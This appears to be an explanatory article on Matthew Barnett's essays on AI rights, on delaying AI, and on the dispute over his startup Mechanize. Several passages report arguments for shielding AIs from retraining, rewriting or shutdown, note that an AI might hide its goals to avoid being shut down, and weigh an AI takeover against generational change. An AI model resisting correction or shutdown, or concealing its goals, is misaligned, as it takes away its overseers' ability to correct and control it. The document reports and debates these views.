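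Kaspar Brandner raised a different worry, that if AIs can multiply and each copy has rights, they could soon outnumber humans and press for more rights, including the vote. He argued that people should therefore refuse to grant the first ones. Barnett answered that a growing population usually makes existing people richer, even as their share of the world's wealth falls, and that a population cap could prevent overcrowding. He noted that a human population growing just 1% a year would multiply more than 10^43 times in 10,000 years. Brandner replied that whoever creates an AI may profit from it while later generations bear much of the burden. He also thought that people value control over their lives as well as wealth, so they could be rich and still feel trapped in "a golden cage".

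### The argument from fairness

In *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy*, Barnett asked why people let a child grow up, gain an adult's freedoms and perhaps become powerful, but would refuse the same to an AI with an equally capable mind. He thought the material a mind runs on could not justify the difference. The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza had made a similar argument in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* (2015). They held that two beings can deserve different moral consideration only if they differ in some relevant way, and that some possible AIs would not differ from humans in any such way. Their argument does not establish whether the AIs companies build will be like this, but Barnett thought advanced agents probably would be.

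He tested the principle by imagining parents who have their children genetically engineered to serve them. The children have legal protection from abuse but no independence, and if one develops a harmless wish of its own, such as collecting paperclips, the parents may replace the child or rewrite its desires. Most people would be horrified, yet Barnett thought much writing on alignment treats AIs this way. The comparison is effective against the view that an AI's only value lies in serving people, but, as Barnett acknowledged, it is weaker against the fear that the AI will turn violent.

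He therefore distinguished peaceful from violent human disempowerment. In the peaceful kind, humans lose most of their share of wealth and influence, but AIs neither rob them nor make the planet uninhabitable. Barnett compared this to the decline of the landed aristocracy, which dominated most societies before the Industrial Revolution and lost that position over the next century or two. Many aristocrats still stayed rich or grew richer by investing in industry, because most of the new wealth did not come at their expense.

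Lukas Finnveden, a commenter, objected to the comparison because other classes overtook the aristocrats by earning wages, while AIs might never earn more than it costs to run them. People could make endless copies of AIs with many different motives, so some would work for just enough to cover their running costs and drive pay down for the rest. Humans, who begin with all the wealth, would keep most of it.

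Barnett saw nothing inherently wrong with subsistence wages. He thought AIs might earn more at first, since capital is now plentiful compared with labour, and regulation might keep wages up by making new AIs expensive to create. For example, he suggested that OpenAI's GPT-4o might earn $20 a month and have money left after paying for its own hosting, though he did not think it was enough of an agent to deserve rights. Finnveden's objection also damages the argument from safety. If an AI earns only enough to cover its running costs, F in the calculation above is close to zero and a profitable crime becomes tempting again.

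The comparison with children has another difficulty, because a company can shape what its AI wants. The commenter taoroalin said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, if given legal status, would sign its rights back to its maker, Anthropic, when asked nicely. Barnett did not reply in the thread. The difficulty is serious for a view that measures well-being by satisfied preferences, since a company could train an AI to want servitude and then satisfy that preference.

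Guive, another commenter, asked how rights could fit with retraining, since doing the same to a human brain would plainly violate the person's rights. Barnett had no firm rule. He compared early training to raising a child and thought training became harder to justify as the AI developed stable, long-term goals of its own. He would take sophisticated resistance to training as a signal to reconsider the ethics. Greenblatt pointed out in the June 2025 discussion that training might remove the resistance without anyone noticing, so a lack of resistance would not show consent.

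### Welfare or rights?

In *AI welfare vs. AI rights*, Barnett suggested that effective altruists who focused on protecting AIs had carried this approach over from animal welfare. He thought it made sense for animals, since a pig benefits from a larger pen and cannot use a bank account. But he expected advanced AIs to be able to negotiate, plan and argue their own case in court, so he thought they would need economic freedoms as well as protection.

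In the main reply, bcforstadt said Barnett's argument shifts attention from the most vulnerable AIs to the most powerful. The most capable AIs may secure their own rights without help, while cheap computing could make simpler minds common, and these would be as dependent as children or animals. bcforstadt also said that freedom from torture matters more than freedom to start a business. Barnett agreed that simpler AIs should not be neglected, but he expected sophisticated AIs to become numerous and wanted to settle their status before they had to fight for it. He added that an AI that owned its hardware or could choose its operator would be harder to abuse.

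That answer helps AIs that can use such powers, but it does little for the AIs bcforstadt was worried about, which cannot use them. Those AIs would still need other people to enforce protections for them.

### AI personhood in law, 2025 and 2026

No AI has the rights Barnett proposed. Salib and Goldstein describe current law as giving AI systems neither rights nor duties, however capable they are. Some American states have gone further. Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws against granting AI legal personhood, and an Ohio legislator introduced a bill in 2025 that would also declare AI systems nonsentient. Legal personhood does not require a humanlike mind. Corporations already make contracts, own property and sue in their own names, and Salib and Goldstein use them as a precedent.

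*Against Coercion* (2026) proposes that AIs own the computing power they need to exist and their weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves. These rights would be inalienable, so an AI could not sign them away, as taoroalin feared it might, but its maker could still influence how it used them. The proposal goes further than Salib and Goldstein's model, in which AIs trade for computing power.

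Other work addresses whether rights would prevent people from stopping a dangerous AI. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) suggests that courts could weigh an AI's rights against human safety, as they already do when two people's rights conflict. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) defends a similar approach and finds no substantive legal obstacle to switching off an AI that has rights, provided the authorities follow due process. The grounds for a shutdown would matter a great deal for Barnett's purposes. If a court could order one merely because an AI had goals of its own, the AI would again have reason to hide them.

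## Should AI be slowed down, and why did founding Mechanize anger his critics?

In his essay of 11 February 2025, Barnett considered whether AI should be delayed, given his claim that AIs would carry on civilisation. Supporters of delay could still argue on utilitarian grounds that AIs would not be conscious, or that they would pursue worse goals than humans. He thought few had argued rigorously for either claim, so he suspected most were simply attached to the human species.

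Barnett compared an AI takeover to ordinary generational change, in which everyone now alive dies and people who do not yet exist come to run the world. He thought both were bad for those who die, but he did not see why being replaced by AIs should be much worse than being replaced by descendants. One commenter answered that shared genes and culture pass on far more of a generation's values than AI training is likely to. Another pointed out that many people who worry about the far future expect it to contain emulated humans, which are digital copies of human minds and have no genes to preserve. Barnett replied that preferring these copies to other AIs was still a preference for the species, in a slightly broader sense. That is a very broad use of "species", since someone might prefer the copies simply because human minds are known to be capable of happiness and decency.

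A third commenter argued that living people want humanity to continue, just as a couple may want a baby rather than a robot. Barnett doubted this wish was very strong, because people spend most of their income on themselves and their families and save little for distant generations. The commenter replied that one person's savings have almost no effect on whether humanity survives. This is a good answer, because people can care deeply about something they cannot influence.

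### How much would delay have to achieve?

Barnett thought people knew so little about the goals of future AIs that they should suspend judgement about whether AIs or humans would create more value. But Greenblatt's figure for the cost of delay, one part in ten billion of cosmic resources a year, makes this difficult. Suppose an AI-run future is worth v times as much as a human-run one, and a delay of T years lowers the probability of a takeover by d. On long-run value alone, delay is worthwhile if:

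d × (1 − v) > T × 10⁻¹⁰

If v is 0.99, meaning that AIs would do 99% as well as humans, a ten-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the probability of a takeover by more than one in ten million. If it lowered that probability by a full percentage point, v would have to be above 0.9999999 for delay to be a mistake. Barnett therefore needs AIs to do at least as well as humans, or almost exactly as well, unless he can show that the calculation is unreliable.

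Uncertainty helps Barnett's argument only if it is almost perfectly balanced. If someone thinks an AI future is equally likely to be worthless or worth twice as much as a human one, v averages 1 and the long-run case for delay disappears. If the odds are 51 to 49 in favour of worthless, v averages 0.98, and a ten-year delay needs to lower the risk by only one in twenty million. Barnett discussed a similar case in the comments, where he thought it would be a mistake to commit to a pause because of a 51% chance that it was beneficial, since people who reasoned this way elsewhere would constantly change course. This is sensible advice about fragile estimates, but a strict utilitarian would still act on the better odds, and Barnett's complaint was that supporters of delay were not being strict utilitarians.

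Barnett's other defence was that he doubted anyone can predictably affect the far future. If the effects of safety work fade with time, as he suggested, the formula no longer applies.

The commenter Arepo suggested a different argument for speed, which does not require AI values to be good. Every year without advanced AI is another year in which a nuclear war or a pandemic could end civilisation. If this danger is one in 10,000 a year and advanced AI would remove it, a ten-year delay would lose about a thousandth of the future's value, far more than the resources lost by starting late. To be worthwhile, the delay would have to lower the risk of takeover by ten percentage points if v is 0.99, or by a fifth of a point if v is 0.5. Another commenter, elifland, favoured a delay of a few years but thought that a delay of hundreds of years would probably do harm because of these other risks.

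### What would delay cost people now alive?

Barnett thought the case for speed was much clearer when he considered only living people. In February 2025, he told Lukas Gloor, a commenter who had asked about a pause, that a ten-year setback to medicine could contribute to the early deaths of "around a billion people alive today". His own calculation in the comments on the delay essay gives a lower figure. He cited Our World in Data for about 63 million deaths a year now and about 74 million in 2035. His average of 68 million a year gives 680 million deaths over ten years, or 8.3% of the world's population. At that rate, it would take nearly 15 years to reach a billion. Even the lower figure holds only if AI would have prevented every one of these deaths, including those from accidents and violence.

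If every death counts equally, a delay breaks even when the percentage-point drop in extinction risk equals the percentage of the population that dies because of the delay. That is about 0.83 points for each year of delay, or 8.3 points for a decade. Barnett gave the example of a ten-year pause that halves a 2% risk. On average, it would save 82 million people from extinction but cause 680 million other deaths. A two-year pause with the same effect would still cause more deaths than it prevented, because 136 million people would die from the delay.

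The commenter he was answering accepted the arithmetic but expected a pause to lower the risk by notably more than one percentage point a year, so their dispute was mostly about facts. Barnett put his own chance of being killed by AI in the next 20 years at roughly 4%. If the risk to everyone is 4%, a delay of more than about five years cannot save more lives than it loses, even if it removes the danger completely. But if the risk is 20%, a two-year delay that removes a tenth of that risk saves slightly more lives than it loses.

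Counting deaths equally also favours Barnett, because most of the people who die during a delay will be old. He justified it by assuming that AI would greatly extend human lifespans, so an 80-year-old who died before the new treatments arrived would lose nearly as much as a child. Suppose instead that the treatments would give the people who die during the delay only ten more years on average, while extinction would take 40 years from the average person. The break-even point for a ten-year delay then falls from 8.3 points to about 2. Greenblatt had said in 2024 that it was unclear whether speeding up AI would be good for living people, partly because it depends on how one weighs the old against the young. The commenter on the delay essay, who was in their mid-twenties, said they would oppose delay much more if they expected to die of old age within five years. Barnett asked whether they had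 any elderly relatives they cared about.

In the essay, Barnett accepted that delay would be rational for someone who thought extinction was likely. He thought acceleration was the more pragmatic choice for people who put the risk below about 15%. But the value of a delay depends on how much it would reduce the risk, not on the size of the risk alone. If ten more years of research cut a 15% risk to 5%, the delay would be worthwhile even by his method of counting.

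His low estimate of the risk was consistent with the optimism about alignment that he had based on GPT-4 in early 2024. By late 2026, much more capable models were carrying out long tasks as agents, and methods for aligning and monitoring them were still imperfect.

### Would people use the extra time well?

Neither calculation shows that a delay would lower the risk. Emre Kaplan argued in February 2024 that it would, because the changes AI brings will probably be irreversible and people are still learning about AI. Kaplan thought more time to study and plan would make humanity less likely to lock in a poor outcome. Barnett replied that the same reasoning would have favoured delaying the Industrial Revolution, along with much other social and moral progress. Michael_PJ, another commenter, was less sure that such a delay would have been wrong. He thought people at the time probably could not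 have used the extra information, but if they could, caution might have been right even though things turned out well.

A year later, Gloor argued to Barnett that even if AIs' interests matter as much as human ones and a future full of AIs would be just as good, it would make sense to pause and study how to build them well. Some AIs might have better social instincts than others or be better at forming peaceful coalitions. They might also do better in a world with reliable lie detectors than in one full of disinformation. Greenblatt had made a similar point in 2024, saying that even someone who preferred AI values to human ones would probably do more good by improving those values further than by speeding up AI.

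This argument does not depend on favouring humans, so Barnett could not answer it with his charge of bias. He said instead that more time does not guarantee better AIs. Researchers might use it to train AIs to serve existing interests or to preserve the status quo. He also expected a pause to require coercion and surveillance, especially once AI became important to the economy, and he thought the controls would be far more burdensome than those on nuclear weapons. He preferred to offer AIs legal rights.

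Barnett conceded that a short pause of known length might help somewhat if people used it to improve how they build AIs and it had no other downsides. His worry about state power is most convincing against a long or open-ended pause, a possibility he had discussed in a September 2023 essay. It is less convincing against delaying the release of one powerful system by a few months, since such a delay might need far less policing. He did not estimate how much liberty people would lose under a pause, so it is hard to weigh that loss against the risk of a takeover.

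### The founding of Mechanize

On 17 April 2025, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) announced Mechanize, a startup that aims to make "the full automation of the economy" possible. Tamay Besiroglu had co-founded Epoch AI, and Ege Erdil was a researcher there. The founders planned to build simulated workplaces in which AI agents could practise using a computer, working with others and finishing long tasks despite interruptions. The agents would learn through reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for success. The company would also produce training data and benchmarks, which are standard tests of what AI can do. The founders called the potential market "absurdly large", since workers around the world earn about $60 trillion a year.

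The backers they listed include the technology investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross, the Stripe co-founder Patrick Collison, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and the AI researcher Sholto Douglas. They also listed Marcus Abramovitch, and someone of that name later joined the Forum argument about the company, mostly on Barnett's side.

Press coverage was immediate and often unfriendly. Dyos (2025) reported in Fortune's *A tech founder is getting skewered online* that X users were attacking Besiroglu and questioning Epoch's integrity. One wrote that the launch seemed to confirm that Epoch's research had been feeding into work on the most advanced AI. Epoch did not immediately comment to Fortune, but Arab Times quoted an Epoch director joking on X about getting "a comms crisis" as a birthday present. Besiroglu argued that wages could rise as people moved into jobs that AI could not do, and that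 people also have income from rents, dividends and welfare.

According to The Decoder's *Mechanize is building digital offices to train AI agents*, the company's first target was software development, a narrower task than automating everything. In 2026, Rocketlist's jobs directory entry *Mechanize, Inc* listed 40 employees and $9 million in funding. If these figures are right, the company was still small, and its effect on the pace of AI is hard to judge from its size alone.

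Mechanize's plan only loosely fits Barnett's case for speed. His main example of the harm from delay was slower medical progress, but he and his colleagues expected most of AI's value to come from automating ordinary work, not from "geniuses in a data center". Rapid economic growth could still pay for better health care and more medical research, but its link to a cure for ageing is indirect. On the Forum, Nick Laing, who described himself as mostly a global health person, asked Barnett whether the startup was meant to do good directly or to earn money for him to give away. Barnett did not answer him in the thread.

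### The "sellout and traitor" dispute

The harshest criticism came from Holly Elmore, executive director of PauseAI US, which campaigns for a pause in AI development. As Dyos reported, she told Besiroglu on X that Mechanize was the opposite of keeping the world safe from powerful AI, and added, "You are a traitor." On 31 May, Barnett wrote that a prominent member of the effective altruism movement had called him a "sellout and traitor" simply because he had co-founded an AI startup. Commenters took him to mean Elmore. He complained that slowing AI down had become a "sacred" value for much of the movement and that such reactions were like those of a cult.

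Michael Dickens, a commenter, said Barnett had accepted money meant for AI safety and was now allegedly using the results to speed AI up, which would be a betrayal if true. He did not object to starting a company in itself. Dickens at first described the funders as people who wanted to slow AI down, but changed this to people who wanted to study AI trends to make AI safer after another commenter, Chris Leong, objected. He also came to blame Besiroglu more than Barnett, because Besiroglu had helped found Epoch and might have misrepresented its purpose.

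Barnett denied ever taking money earmarked for slowing AI and using it to speed AI up. He said Mechanize was a new company with separate funding. He and his co-founders did not plan to make meaningful use of benchmarks, datasets or tools from his previous jobs. As far as he knew, the grant that had supported him at Epoch did not mention slowing AI down. He also thought it absurd that an employee should owe permanent loyalty to the views of a former employer's donors.

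Leong found the word "meaningfully" too vague to be sure what Barnett had denied. His main complaint was about trust, and it applied even if no money had been misused. He argued that groups that forecast AI progress benefit from hiring people who disagree about its risks, and that outsiders need to be able to share information freely with these groups. If staff then use what they have learned to profit from the AI boom, funders will hesitate to support such groups and others will stop talking to them. He admitted that no clear rule had forbidden this, but thought that communities often create rules after someone does something that shocks them. He was willing to call the founding of Mechanize "a betrayal of sorts".

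Barnett objected that people were treating an accusation as credible without evidence and despite his denial. Leong answered that many in the movement, himself included, had been too trusting of OpenAI and Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur and donor later convicted of fraud. Barnett eventually conceded that calling the behaviour cult-like had probably made the argument worse.

A commenter called Jason thought Barnett had answered too weak a version of the criticism by rejecting a lifelong duty, since his critics needed only a temporary one. He imagined a young lawyer who trains for several years at an environmental group, then uses that training to get a lucrative job with a timber company. Jason would consider that lawyer something of a traitor, but probably not Barnett. He added that governments often place temporary restrictions on what former officials may do, partly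 because even the appearance of misconduct damages trust. By that standard, critics would only need to show that Barnett's old and new jobs were closely related. There was some overlap, since Barnett had worked on trends in AI and Mechanize planned to build benchmarks, but that is not evidence that he took anything with him from his old job.

The commenter Guive noted that Barnett had argued publicly against slowing AI for at least two and a half years, so nobody could reasonably say he had betrayed a cause he claimed to support. This is a strong defence against the charge of betrayal, but it does not address Leong's worry about what other groups will now share with forecasters.

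Nobody in the thread produced the terms of Epoch's grants or showed that Mechanize had used Epoch's work. Leong doubted that Open Philanthropy, a major funder of Epoch, had aimed to slow AI down rather than fund a better understanding of it. Ozzie Gooen, who wanted Barnett's team and the movement to keep talking, said he was unsure what the funders had believed or what conditions they had set.

Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, thought Elmore's post was unreasonable and saw no betrayal of Epoch's funders. As far as he could tell, the founders had gained little from them beyond skills and reputation. He was happy for Barnett to call himself an effective altruist, as long as Barnett was sincere about his reasons for starting the company. But Nanda also thought that Mechanize would probably do harm, and that a community that believed this could reasonably stop giving Mechanize's founders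 the informal help members usually give one another. Guive asked what that would mean in practice, but Nanda did not reply to him in the thread.
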